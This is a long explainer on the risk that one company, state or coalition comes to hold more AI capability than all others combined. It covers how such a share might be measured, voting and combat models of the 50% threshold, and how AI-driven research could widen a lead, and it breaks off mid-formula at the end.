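# One actor with more AI capability than all others combined: the risk, the threshold and its measurement

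## What does it mean for one actor to hold more AI capability than all others combined?

Artificial intelligence (AI) gives whoever controls it a supply of skilled work, from writing software to scientific research. A few companies build the most capable systems, known as the frontier. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another in capability over the previous couple of years. She also wrote that if AI takes over much of the work of improving AI, the leading company could pull ahead and soon own systems that neither ordinary institutions nor any other AI could adequately defend against.

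The combined threshold is the point at which one actor's AI capability exceeds the sum of all other actors' capability. It is one way to mark the danger of power concentration, in which a few people gain control over decisions that many people or institutions used to share. This can happen even if the leading actor's AI does exactly what that actor wants.

The idea has no standard statement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) mentions a country or coalition much more powerful than the rest of the world combined. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) replies to people who doubt that any single project could out-innovate the rest of the world combined. No published policy appears to test, in those words, whether one actor has more AI capability than all others combined. The nearest is a clause in Anthropic's safety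 policy for the case where the company is in the lead. People in the industry are also discussing the situation. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described three endgames for AI to his staff. In one of them, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI runs.

### Who counts as an actor

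An actor here is a company, state, coalition or small group that controls AI systems and decides what to use them for. It can be hard to tell where one actor ends and another begins. In the United States, companies have the strongest motive and ability to build powerful AI, while the military and other parts of the government would carry out most of the AI-enabled actions that foreign states fear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think this division matters less than it seems, because the government can buy capabilities from the companies or form closer ties with them, and foreign states may assume a close link even where none exists. They note that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as an extension of American state power.

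A government can also take over a company. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) compares a private company, a single government and a consortium of governments as the first builder of human-level AI. It rates the company least likely to end up ruling the world, because the company's own government starts with far more hard power and can monitor or seize it. A coalition can also count as one actor, and Kokotajlo treats a successful one as just another project.

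The terms are easier to distinguish in an invented world where four actors have enough AI capability to count. Alder and Cedar are companies in the same country, Birch is a state with nuclear missiles on submarines, and Dune is a coalition of smaller states.

### The best system and the total amount of work

"AI capability" can refer to how good an actor's best system is, or to how much work all of its systems can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly distinguish the abilities of the best models from the collective capabilities of all the AI running in the world. They call the latter "AI research effort" and measure it by the number of remote human researchers needed to make the same contribution.

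Effective AI labour extends their measure to every kind of work and applies it to one actor. It is the work an actor's AI can do in a given time, counting the number of copies, their speed and their quality. As a first approximation:

effective AI labour = copies × speed × quality

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) presents a scenario, used in interviews with AI researchers, in which a company replaces each employee with 30 digital copies. Each copy has the employee's skills and thinks 30 times as fast as a human, so the company has 30 × 30 = 900 times as much labour of the same quality.

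Quantities of labour can be added across actors because two workforces can work side by side. If Birch's AI does the work of 40,000 skilled people and Cedar's does the work of 35,000, together they do the work of 75,000. Test scores can't be added this way. If one system scores 60% on an exam and another scores 50%, the two together do not score 110%.

Adding benchmark scores together is an easy but mistaken way to measure combined capability. The Remote Labor Index, for example, tests how often AI completes real freelance projects to a standard that a client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5's score exceeds the sum of the other two, 14.6%, but this doesn't show that it has more capability than both combined.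 The two weaker models may have completed many of the same projects, and the scores would be the same whether each developer could run ten copies or ten million. The sum also doesn't compare one actor with the others, because Anthropic made two of the three models.

So the combined threshold has to be a comparison of labour. The leader crosses it when it has more effective AI labour than everyone else combined, which is the same as having more than half of the world total.

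Quality is the term in the formula that makes capability hard to add up. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player alive, beat a team called "the world". Four world-class players suggested the team's moves, and tens of thousands of participants analysed them and voted. On some tasks, no number of weaker minds can match one stronger mind, so any total depends on an exchange rate between quality and quantity, which will vary by task. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) avoids this problem by modelling a nation's AI power as its total computing capacity, which is simple to add up but leaves out how well anyone uses the machines.

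Research progress also does not rise in proportion to labour. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a hypothetical AI company with 50 times the workforce of a normal one, 50 times the working time and only world-class staff, but no extra computing power for experiments. That is at least 2,500 times the labour, but the essay's best guess is that research would go about 20 times as fast.

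### Four positions that are easy to confuse

Here are three states of the invented world. The figures are effective AI labour, in thousands of skilled human workers.

| Alder's position | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dune | Alder's rivals together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45 | 40 | 35 | 25 | 100 |
| Far ahead of the second | 80 | 40 | 35 | 25 | 100 |
| More than all others combined | 120 | 40 | 35 | 25 | 100 |

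At 45, Alder is ahead, but its lead has few consequences. Public argument about an "AI race" is mostly about this kind of lead, which people assume will grow into the larger ones. For example, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that some writers think reaching superintelligence first could let a state or another actor take over the world. At 80, Alder has twice the labour of its nearest rival, but the other three would still have more if they pooled their efforts. At 120, it has crossed the combined threshold.

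People more often state a lead in months. Lead time is how long the next-best actor needs to match what the leader has now, and it can be converted into a difference in labour only if the growth rate is known. In the middle row, Birch has half of Alder's labour. If both are on the same growth path and AI labour doubles every year, Birch is a year behind. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort could grow at least 25-fold a year once it rivals human research effort, and at that rate Birch would be less than three months behind. Share of economic output is a different measure, because it depends on factories and natural resources as well as on AI. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines whether a leader could come to produce more than everyone else.

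The table has no row for the remaining position, being able to defeat all others, because labour alone does not determine whether an actor holds it. Even at 120, Alder still faces Birch's submarines. Much stronger sides have often failed to win. Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and argues that being "merely much more powerful" than a rival is not enough to impose one's will on it.

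Alder might also win from 80. In Kokotajlo's simple model, every project can use all public innovations plus the ones it keeps secret. The project with the largest secret hoard then has the most advanced technology, even though its rivals together innovate faster. He argues that a wide enough technological gap is decisive, because several times in the last 300 years one nation could have conquered the world as it had stood 30 years earlier. This is his own reading of history, and he says he is not a historian. But the model is enough to show that an actor might be able to defeat everyone without crossing the combined threshold. An actor might also cross the threshold and still be unable to defeat everyone.

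### Decisive strategic advantage and singleton

The usual term for the far end of this scale is "decisive strategic advantage", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has this advantage when its superiority, in technology and otherwise, is great enough to give it "complete world domination" if it chooses. Later writers have tried to make this definition testable. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) requires the actor to have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. In Patell and Guest's version, the actor can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. They add that it would first have to reduce the harm from retaliation to a bearable level.

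Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, asks instead whether an actor can stop all others from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. He also requires that the actor plausibly have the political will to do so, which Bostrom treated as separate from the advantage. By his criteria, a weapon that no democracy would use gives a democracy no decisive advantage, though it might give one to a terrorist group.

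*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine, and he thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. The routes he lists to a singleton include one agency gaining a decisive lead in AI, as well as the worldwide spread of a self-enforcing moral code.

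The three ideas are easy to tell apart in the invented world. Alder at 120, with Birch's missiles intact, is past the combined threshold but has no decisive strategic advantage. If Alder finds a way to disable the missiles and everything else its rivals could use against it, it gains that advantage, but there is no singleton until it uses the advantage to take charge. The four actors could also found a world government by treaty while Alder was at 45, which would create a singleton with nobody over the threshold.

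### Thresholds and triggers

Most proposed AI limits are absolute thresholds, which depend on what a system can do or how much computing power trained it, regardless of what rivals have. Anthropic's "capability thresholds" are an example. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) explains that each one is a level of ability that makes an AI dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards. The essay *Keep the Future Human* would impose stricter verification on any computing cluster able to perform 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second.

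OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 would also limit AI capability without comparing one company with another, although its wording may suggest otherwise. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want the leading companies to agree on limits to how smart AI gets, with safeguards required before each step up. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman's phrase "relative to people". The limit is measured against human ability, so all the companies could exceed it together.

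The combined threshold is relative because it depends on how an actor compares with other actors. In the middle row of the table, Alder has 80 and its rivals have 100 between them. If all four actors double their labour, they move closer to every absolute threshold, but Alder is no closer to the combined one. If Cedar goes bankrupt and its machines stand idle, the rivals fall to 65 and Alder crosses the combined threshold without having improved. If instead the government of Alder's country takes control of Alder and Cedar, the two become a single actor with 115, against 65 for the rest.

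Different kinds of threshold can be used together. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), experts rated 98 statements and generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose. They were divided over the role of thresholds based on training compute.

A threshold needs a trigger to have any effect. A trigger is a condition that, once met, obliges someone to take a stated action. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes how this works for absolute thresholds. A company or regulator names a "tripwire" capability, such as giving many people the expertise to build weapons of mass destruction, and commits to specific protections if a model reaches it. A trigger for the combined threshold would also have to specify who must act, and how.

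### The argument in steps

The case for such a trigger rests on five premises.

1. One actor's lead in AI can grow until its effective AI labour exceeds that of all other actors combined.
2. An actor with a lead of that size could override the others, even if they joined forces.
3. The result may be irreversible.
4. Outsiders can detect the approach to the threshold in time to respond.
5. Acting before an actor crosses the threshold is better than acting afterwards, once the costs and risks of acting are included.

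Therefore, governments or other institutions should set up a trigger in advance and tie it to the combined threshold.

The second and third premises link a large lead to a disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts either must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The second premise requires less than a decisive strategic advantage, since an actor might override everyone else on trade or on the rules for AI without being able to conquer them. The third premise requires only a serious chance of permanence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a stronger doctrine, that a leader past a certain point can hold or widen its lead indefinitely.

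If the fifth premise is right and it is better to act beforehand, a trigger that fires when one actor passes half of the world's AI labour is too late. The threshold would have to be lower, perhaps where Alder has 80 out of 180, or 44% of the total, and its rivals together still have more.

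## Why compare the leader with all its rivals together?

A leader that is stronger than any single rival may still be weaker than several of them acting together. As long as the rivals together have more capability than the leader, they can in principle stop it from doing something they all oppose. Once the leader has more than half of all AI capability, even a coalition of all its rivals cannot outweigh it.

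Scholars of international relations have long argued over a version of this idea. According to balance-of-power theory, no state comes to dominate a system of several states, because the others see the danger and act against it. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, distinguish two ways to resist a leading state. The others can form an alliance against it, or each can build up its own strength, often by copying the leader's technology and institutions.

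The rivals' combined total matters because rivals can form alliances. A world is usually called unipolar when one state is too strong for the others to counterbalance but not strong enough to run a global empire. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued that once power is concentrated beyond a certain threshold, the usual constraints on the leading state largely stop working.

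MacAskill and Moorhouse apply similar reasoning to a period of explosive growth driven by AI. They write that an actor "much more powerful" than everyone else combined could become the de facto world government. Their condition differs from the combined threshold because it covers power in general, including armies and factories as well as AI labour, and because "much more powerful" suggests a share well above half. They make the point in passing, in a list of ways values could become entrenched.

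### Why half matters in a vote

The reasoning is exact in a majority vote. The Banzhaf index, which Lionel Penrose invented in 1946 and John Banzhaf reinvented in 1965, measures how often a voter can change the outcome. A member of a coalition with enough votes to win is critical if its departure would make the coalition lose. A voter's index is its share of all the critical positions across all such coalitions.

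Suppose that Alder has 45% of the world's AI labour, Birch 25%, Cedar 20% and Dune 10%, close to the middle row of the earlier table. If each percentage point counts as one vote, eight coalitions have a majority.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| Alder, Birch | 70 | Alder, Birch |
| Alder, Cedar | 65 | Alder, Cedar |
| Alder, Dune | 55 | Alder, Dune |
| Alder, Birch, Cedar | 90 | Alder |
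| Alder, Birch, Dune | 80 | Alder |
| Alder, Cedar, Dune | 75 | Alder |
| Birch, Cedar, Dune | 55 | Birch, Cedar, Dune |
| All four | 100 | None |

Alder holds six of the twelve critical positions and each rival holds two, so Alder has half of the voting power and each rival has a sixth. Birch has the same power as Dune, despite having two and a half times as many votes.

Now suppose the shares are 55, 20, 15 and 10. Every winning coalition needs Alder's votes but would still win if any other member left. Alder therefore has all of the voting power, even though its rivals hold 45 votes.

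If the rivals keep their relative sizes, Alder's index stays at one half while its share rises from 39% to just under 50%. The index then jumps to one, so anyone watching only the index would get no warning.

The table also shows why it matters who counts as a single actor. Birch, Cedar and Dune together have 55 votes, the same number that gives Alder complete control in the second case. If they merged, the new actor would itself exceed the combined threshold. As a coalition they are less dangerous, because any of the three can end the majority by leaving. An alliance against the leader is therefore a safeguard only while its members are free to leave.

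All this depends on the voting rule. If decisions required two thirds of the votes, Alder with 55 would still need Birch or Cedar, and its index would be 60%. The index also treats every coalition as equally likely. Models based on how people vote give different results. Actors with powerful AI wouldn't choose their allies at random either. Alder and Cedar are companies in the same country, and their government might not let Cedar join a foreign coalition against Alder.

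### Why a fight is less clear-cut

In a real conflict, nobody counts the AI labour on each side and declares the larger side the winner. Economists often model contests with a formula in which more resources only improve the odds:

leader's chance of winning = L<sup>m</sup> / (L<sup>m</sup> + R<sup>m</sup>)

Here L is the leader's resources, R is its rivals' combined resources, and m sets how much a resource advantage counts. The table gives the leader's chance of beating a united coalition.

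| Leader's share of resources | Majority vote | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0% | 45% | 40% | 27% |
| 50% | Tie | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 100% | 55% | 60% | 73% |
| 70% | 100% | 70% | 84% | 99% |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 94% | 99.9% |

When m is 2, a rise from 45% to 55% of resources takes the leader's chance of winning from 40% to 60%, which still leaves the coalition a good chance. The curve gets steeper as m rises, and a majority vote is the limiting case in which m is infinite. Nobody knows what value of m would suit a conflict between actors with advanced AI, so the formula can't show how much safety the world would lose at 50%.

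Lanchester's square law, which the engineer Frederick Lanchester devised during the First World War, models the fighting itself. Two forces shoot at each other from a distance, and each loses fighters at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still shooting. If all the fighters are equally effective, the larger force wins, and the number it has left follows from the starting numbers:

survivors² = larger force² − smaller force²

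In this model the winner changes at the halfway point, as in a vote, but the winner's losses shrink gradually as its lead grows. A leader with 51 units against 49 wins but loses nearly three quarters of its force, leaving it with only 14 units. With 55 against 45 it keeps 32, and with 80 against 20 it keeps 77. A leader just over the combined threshold could therefore win such a war and still be much worse off than if it had never fought.

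The square law is a crude guide even to ordinary battles. It doesn't apply to machine guns, unguided artillery or nuclear weapons, and Robert Helmbold found in statistical work on past battles that the ratio of forces predicts the winner poorly. The law is an even cruder guide to AI labour, because an actor has to turn that labour into weapons, money or influence before it can coerce anyone.

### Rivals that fail to unite

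The combined threshold may be too high, because it assumes that the rivals act as one. Under Lanchester's law, Alder's 45 units lose to a united force of 55, which has 32 left. But if Alder can fight its rivals one at a time, it beats Birch's 25 with 37 units left, then Cedar's 20 with 32 left, then Dune's 10 with 30 left. Alder could beat all three this way with a starting force of only 34, which would be 38% of the 89 units then in play.

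Rivals have failed to unite many times in history. Kaufman and colleagues note that balance-of-power theory rests mainly on evidence from modern Europe, so they assembled eight studies of other systems, including the Assyrian Empire, the rise of Rome and China's Warring States. In these systems, one state repeatedly came to dominate. However, these were farming societies, in which conquering land directly made the conqueror richer and stronger, and AI-based power may not grow in the same way.

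Their explanations for the failure of coalitions carry over more easily. Stopping a would-be conqueror benefits every threatened state, whether or not it helped, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. A weak state may prefer to join the stronger side in return for mild treatment or a share of the gains. States may also disagree about who the main threat is, and a coalition against one power can clear the way for another. An ambitious leader can make these problems worse by offering its rivals separate deals.

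A coalition against the leader may become less likely as the leader approaches the combined threshold. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) studied coalitions over the last five centuries and found that states in Europe often allied against a dominant power, but that this was much less common in the global maritime system. At sea, greater concentration of power led to fewer and smaller coalitions against the leading power, and to more and larger alliances with it. The paper's explanation is that sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers. A leading AI company that sells its services worldwide might seem similarly unthreatening, and its customers would have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

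The United States already has a navy ahead of all others combined, according to *Unrest Assured*, which also puts its military spending at close to half of the world total. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, wrote that no other great power had enjoyed such material advantages. Yet no grand military alliance formed against the United States after the Cold War. Wohlforth had argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that American dominance would be durable and peaceful, and that the main threat to it was American withdrawal from world affairs. The review article *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009) concluded that evidence against balance-of-power theory was mounting, and that at best a weak version of the theory might survive.

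The difficulty of forming a coalition also came up in the comments under Kokotajlo's 2019 essay, which argued that one project could gain a decisive lead even if AI progress is gradual. One commenter expected any opposing coalition to look much like the ordinary world economy, in which companies sell one another access to their inventions, and expected a project that hoarded its inventions to earn less and fall behind in computing power. Kokotajlo replied that such an open coalition could not keep its discoveries from the leader, which would use them while keeping its own discoveries secret. To prevent this, the coalition would need something close to a worldwide embargo or would have to give a few people control.

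The commenter asked why it should be easier for the leader to spy on everyone else than the reverse. Kokotajlo answered that a large part of the world contains many groups, some of which will leak or sell secrets. He expected some projects to ally, but thought two or three coalitions of almost equal strength were more likely than a single alliance of everyone against the leader.

Kokotajlo conceded that a secretive project's lead could shrink if AI made the whole economy grow very fast, because investors who could afford to fund it one year might be relatively poor the next. He suggested that a government could avoid this problem by taxing the growing economy to pay for the project. The commenter also pointed out that a project with more computing power than all others combined would already account for a large part of the world's spending, and would be more like a coalition of states than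 a company. Kokotajlo agreed that a decisive advantage was significantly more likely with a state involved. He later wrote that his original argument contained a big mistake, although one reviewer thought its core claim still held.

Much of the dispute is about whether AI progress comes mainly from computing power or from a few talented people talking to one another. A coalition can pool computers fairly easily, so if computing power matters most, the rivals' total is a better guide to what they could do together. Adding up the rivals' labour will exaggerate their strength if progress depends on close-knit teams and secrets.

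Even rivals willing to unite need time to do so, and they have to know they are in danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a single large aircraft hangar, so an actor might be able to build such a force quickly and in secret. A coalition formed after an attack would be too late, however large its members' share of the world's AI labour had been.

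### Rivals that only need to hold out

The combined threshold may also be too low, because rivals can check a leader without defeating it. They only have to make its demands too hard to enforce, and defence sometimes takes fewer resources than attack.

In Lanchester's model, if each defender is twice as effective as an attacker, the leader needs 1.41 times as many units as its rivals combined, or 59% of the total. If each defender is four times as effective, the leader needs twice as many units, or 67%. The Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz similarly thought that in ordinary cases a two-to-one advantage was enough to ensure victory, however unfavourable the other circumstances. Nuclear weapons could raise the requirement much further, because a few surviving missiles could do more damage than the leader would accept.

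New technology could also favour the attacker. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that defending against a drone swarm now costs far more than fielding one. If attackers were twice as effective as defenders, a leader could beat a united coalition with only 41% of the total. A difference in effectiveness of up to twofold, in either direction, could therefore put the crossing point anywhere from 41% to 59%. That range is wider than the gap between Alder's shares in the two voting examples, 45% and 55%.

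The American case shows that even a dominant military has limits. CISSM, a centre for security studies at the University of Maryland, disputes Brooks and Wohlforth's more recent claim that the world is still unipolar. It notes that the US defence budget is approaching $1 trillion, yet policymakers and experts routinely argue that the country can no longer meet its commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at the same time. The United States is also trying to enlist India, Japan and other Asian countries against China, which CISSM thinks would be unnecessary if it were the only dominant power. A leader in AI might also have to act in many places at once, although it could copy its workforce, which no army can do.

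The rivals' total can also grow. Kaufman and colleagues cite the argument that modern Europe stayed balanced partly because powers from its edges, notably Russia and the United States, entered the system. In AI, a state that had no serious programme when the leader crossed the threshold might start one in response. This would help only if the newcomer's capability could grow faster than the leader's.

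### How principled is the line?

Comparing the leader with all its rivals combined reflects their joint ability to resist it, which a comparison with the second-placed actor alone misses. Suppose the leader has 40 units of AI labour and its nearest rival has 20. If the only other actor has 10, the leader has more than both rivals together. If there are instead five rivals with 20 units each, they have 100 in total, and any three of them could form a coalition that outweighs the leader. The lead over second place is the same in both cases, but the rivals are much better able to resist in the second.

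The 50% threshold is harder to justify. Above it, the leader has more AI capability than a coalition of all its rivals, but resistance would fail at exactly that point only if the rivals were fully united and AI labour were equally useful for attack and defence. Neither condition is likely to hold. The figure is still convenient because it is easy to state and treats all actors alike. Regulators use similar round numbers elsewhere. EU competition law, for example, presumes that a firm with half of a market is dominant.

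If the threshold is too low, governments may restrict an actor that its rivals could still have checked, and if it is too high, they may not act until the rivals can no longer resist. A government that doubts the rivals would unite therefore has reason to act at a lower share, perhaps around the 38% at which a leader in Lanchester's model could defeat Birch, Cedar and Dune one by one.

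## How could a lead of a few months become a lead over everyone?

A company three months ahead of its rivals usually has somewhat better models, and by the time they catch up it has moved on to the next ones. The main argument that such a lead could become much larger depends on AI doing AI research. As AI takes over the work of improving AI, progress speeds up, and far more of it happens in three months than it does now. Rivals that are still only three months behind then have much weaker systems than the leader. Researchers call this kind of rapid, self-reinforcing progress an intelligence explosion.

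### The frontrunner argument

Bostrom made an early version of the argument in *Superintelligence*. He compared the length of the "takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, with the gap between the leading project and the next one. Suppose the projects are months apart. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and none is likely to get far ahead. For takeoffs of intermediate length, he thought either result was possible.

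Many people found the fast case unrealistic. Kokotajlo says they expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, with many projects growing steadily, trading with one another and stealing one another's technology.

Cotra, who warned about the leading company in June 2026, thinks there is a good chance that a lead of a few months would be enough if the company holds it around the time of "AI research parity", one of her milestones on the way to automated research. Her warning doesn't depend on a takeoff that lasts only days, but she says the details depend heavily on takeoff speed.

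### How fast progress would have to be

Suppose that the AI labour an actor gets from a given amount of computing power grows by a factor g each year. A rival that trails by L years has today what the leader had L years ago, so the leader has g<sup>L</sup> times as much. Against n equal rivals, the leader crosses the combined threshold when

g<sup>L</sup> > n

If five rivals are three months behind, L is 0.25 and g must exceed 5<sup>4</sup>, which is 625. The table gives the yearly growth at which the leader's capability equals that of all its rivals combined.

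| Number of equal rivals | 3 months behind | 6 months behind | 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16-fold | 4-fold | 2-fold |
| 3 | 81-fold | 9-fold | 3-fold |
| 5 | 625-fold | 25-fold | 5-fold |
| 10 | 10,000-fold | 100-fold | 10-fold |

If labour grows sixfold a year, a three-month lead gives the leader only about 1.6 times as much labour as each rival. Against five rivals, the leader would have 24% of the total, compared with 17% if all six were level.

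Figures that MacAskill and Moorhouse collected on recent progress lead to a similar result. They estimate that better training algorithms make training roughly three times as efficient each year, and that techniques applied after the main training run give another threefold gain, for a total of about ninefold. At that rate, the leader would have 1.7 times as much labour as each rival. These figures measure savings in the computing power needed for training, so they are only a rough guide to labour. Companies also increase the computing power used in their largest training runs about 4.5-fold each year, but this doesn't widen the gap if rivals' computing power grows equally fast.

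The formula assumes that all actors have equal computing power and follow the same path, with the rivals a fixed time behind. It also assumes that differences in quality convert neatly into quantities of labour, but the Kasparov game showed that they don't always.

Real rivals are unlikely to be equally far behind, and this helps the leader. If three rivals trail by three, six and twelve months, the leader has more capability than all three combined once capability grows more than about 9.5-fold a year. If all three trailed by three months, capability would have to grow more than 81-fold a year.

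### When AI does the research

Progress would have to run about 3.6 times as fast for growth to rise from sixfold to 625-fold a year. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concludes from empirical evidence that AI could produce a large speed-up through better software, without more chips.

Better software lets an actor run more or better AI researchers on the same chips. However, researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, represent the balance between these effects with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1.

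To see why, suppose r is 2. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before, but the AI researchers are working twice as fast, so it takes only 71% as long. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the last, so it takes twice as long even at twice the speed. If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much research at twice the speed, so it takes the same time. The table shows how long successive doublings would take, in months, if the first took six.

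| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

In this simple model, r also determines what happens to a fixed lead time. If r is below 1, growth slows and a three-month lead gives a smaller and smaller advantage. If r is 2, a leader three months ahead of five rivals starts with software 1.3 times as efficient as theirs. The ratio is only 1.8 after a year, but it reaches 5 after 18 months, and the leader crosses the combined threshold. By then its software is about 70 times as efficient as at the start. If r is 1.5, the leader takes 25 months to cross the threshold, and its software has to improve more than 300-fold. In both cases most of the gap opens up near the end, so rivals would have little warning in the early months.

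With r at 2, efficiency would become infinite after about 20 months, which is impossible, so a realistic model needs a ceiling. Davidson and Houlden include one, and they also allow for the initial speed-up from automating research and the waste when many researchers work in parallel. A ceiling could make the leader's advantage brief. If the leader reaches it three months before its rivals, they catch up when they reach it too, unless the leader has used those months to stop them.

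Davidson and Houlden guess that a software intelligence explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into one. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate, which includes gains from added computing power.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that recent progress from all sources, measured in equivalent training compute, has been more than 30-fold a year. Three years of progress at 30-fold a year, compressed into one year, would be 27,000-fold growth. If labour grew at the same rate, the formula gives a leader three months ahead about 13 times as much labour as each rival. That is far more than five such rivals combined, provided they all stayed three months behind.

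Experiments could slow this acceleration, as in the essay on slow corporations, because AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas and large training runs take time. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient. Both could therefore get faster, and progress could keep accelerating.

Estimates of how much faster staff must work to double overall progress vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about five times as fast. It puts the figure in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model at around eight. Anthropic's estimate was roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, which would mean 40 if that gain was fourfold. The essay is very sceptical of that figure and expects a 40-fold speed-up to do much more than double progress.

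### Kokotajlo's argument and the mistake in it

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even a slow takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage. He started from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. If a 30-year technological lead was enough to conquer the world during the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might then be enough. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project would be able to gain such an advantage at 30% or more.

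The project would have to keep its discoveries secret for a few years. Kokotajlo thought this was feasible because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which would not speed up nearly as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. England tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but he thought a whole economy was much leakier than an AI project. The project also would not have to sell its inventions to survive, since AI companies often go years without making a profit.

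He found the flaw himself and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

His illustration is two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens when every project relies only on its own discoveries. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them then grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

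The same correction applies to the formula. Suppose progress becomes four times as fast, so that sixfold growth a year becomes 6<sup>4</sup>, or 1,296-fold. If the leader stays three months ahead, its advantage over each rival rises from 1.6 times to 6 times, and it outweighs five of them. But if the extra progress comes entirely from discoveries that everyone can use, the lead shrinks from three months to about three weeks. The advantage is then the same as before:

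(6<sup>4</sup>)<sup>0.25/4</sup> = 6<sup>0.25</sup> ≈ 1.6

Kokotajlo concluded that a takeoff spread over many projects strongly tends, by its nature, to prevent a decisive advantage. He called this nearly the opposite of his original argument. He still thought leaks would not keep pace with research, but he was unsure whether this would offset that tendency. He also thought a company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage.

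Cotra's argument therefore depends on where the leader gets its discoveries. When thousands of researchers at many companies and universities contribute, competitors share much of any speed-up. If most of the leader's progress comes from AI in its own data centres, and the company keeps the results secret, it could stay about as many months ahead even as progress speeds up.

### How rivals catch up

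Rivals can learn the leader's discoveries by reading what it publishes or hiring its staff. They can also use distillation, which means training their own model on answers from the leader's model. Stealing the leader's model would close the gap at once, although the thief would still need enough chips to run it.

In the formula, fast copying makes it much harder for a leader to outweigh its rivals. If every discovery reaches the rivals within a month, a leader with the same computing power as each rival can outweigh five of them combined only if labour grows about 244 million-fold a year.

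Companies have some control over how fast this happens. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated the pace of research at Anthropic in 2026, the company removed most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Automated research could also reduce the number of employees who know the important results and could take them to a rival.

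Limits on computing power and diminishing returns slow the leader down, and rivals may avoid some of this delay by copying solutions that the leader had to find. But they also slow rivals that have to rediscover everything themselves. For now, catching up is clearly possible. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by October 2026 Google's Gemini was closer to the frontier than at any time since February.

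### Routes that need no faster research

An actor can also grow by acquiring more computing power than its rivals. If it has c times as much as each of them, the condition for crossing the combined threshold becomes

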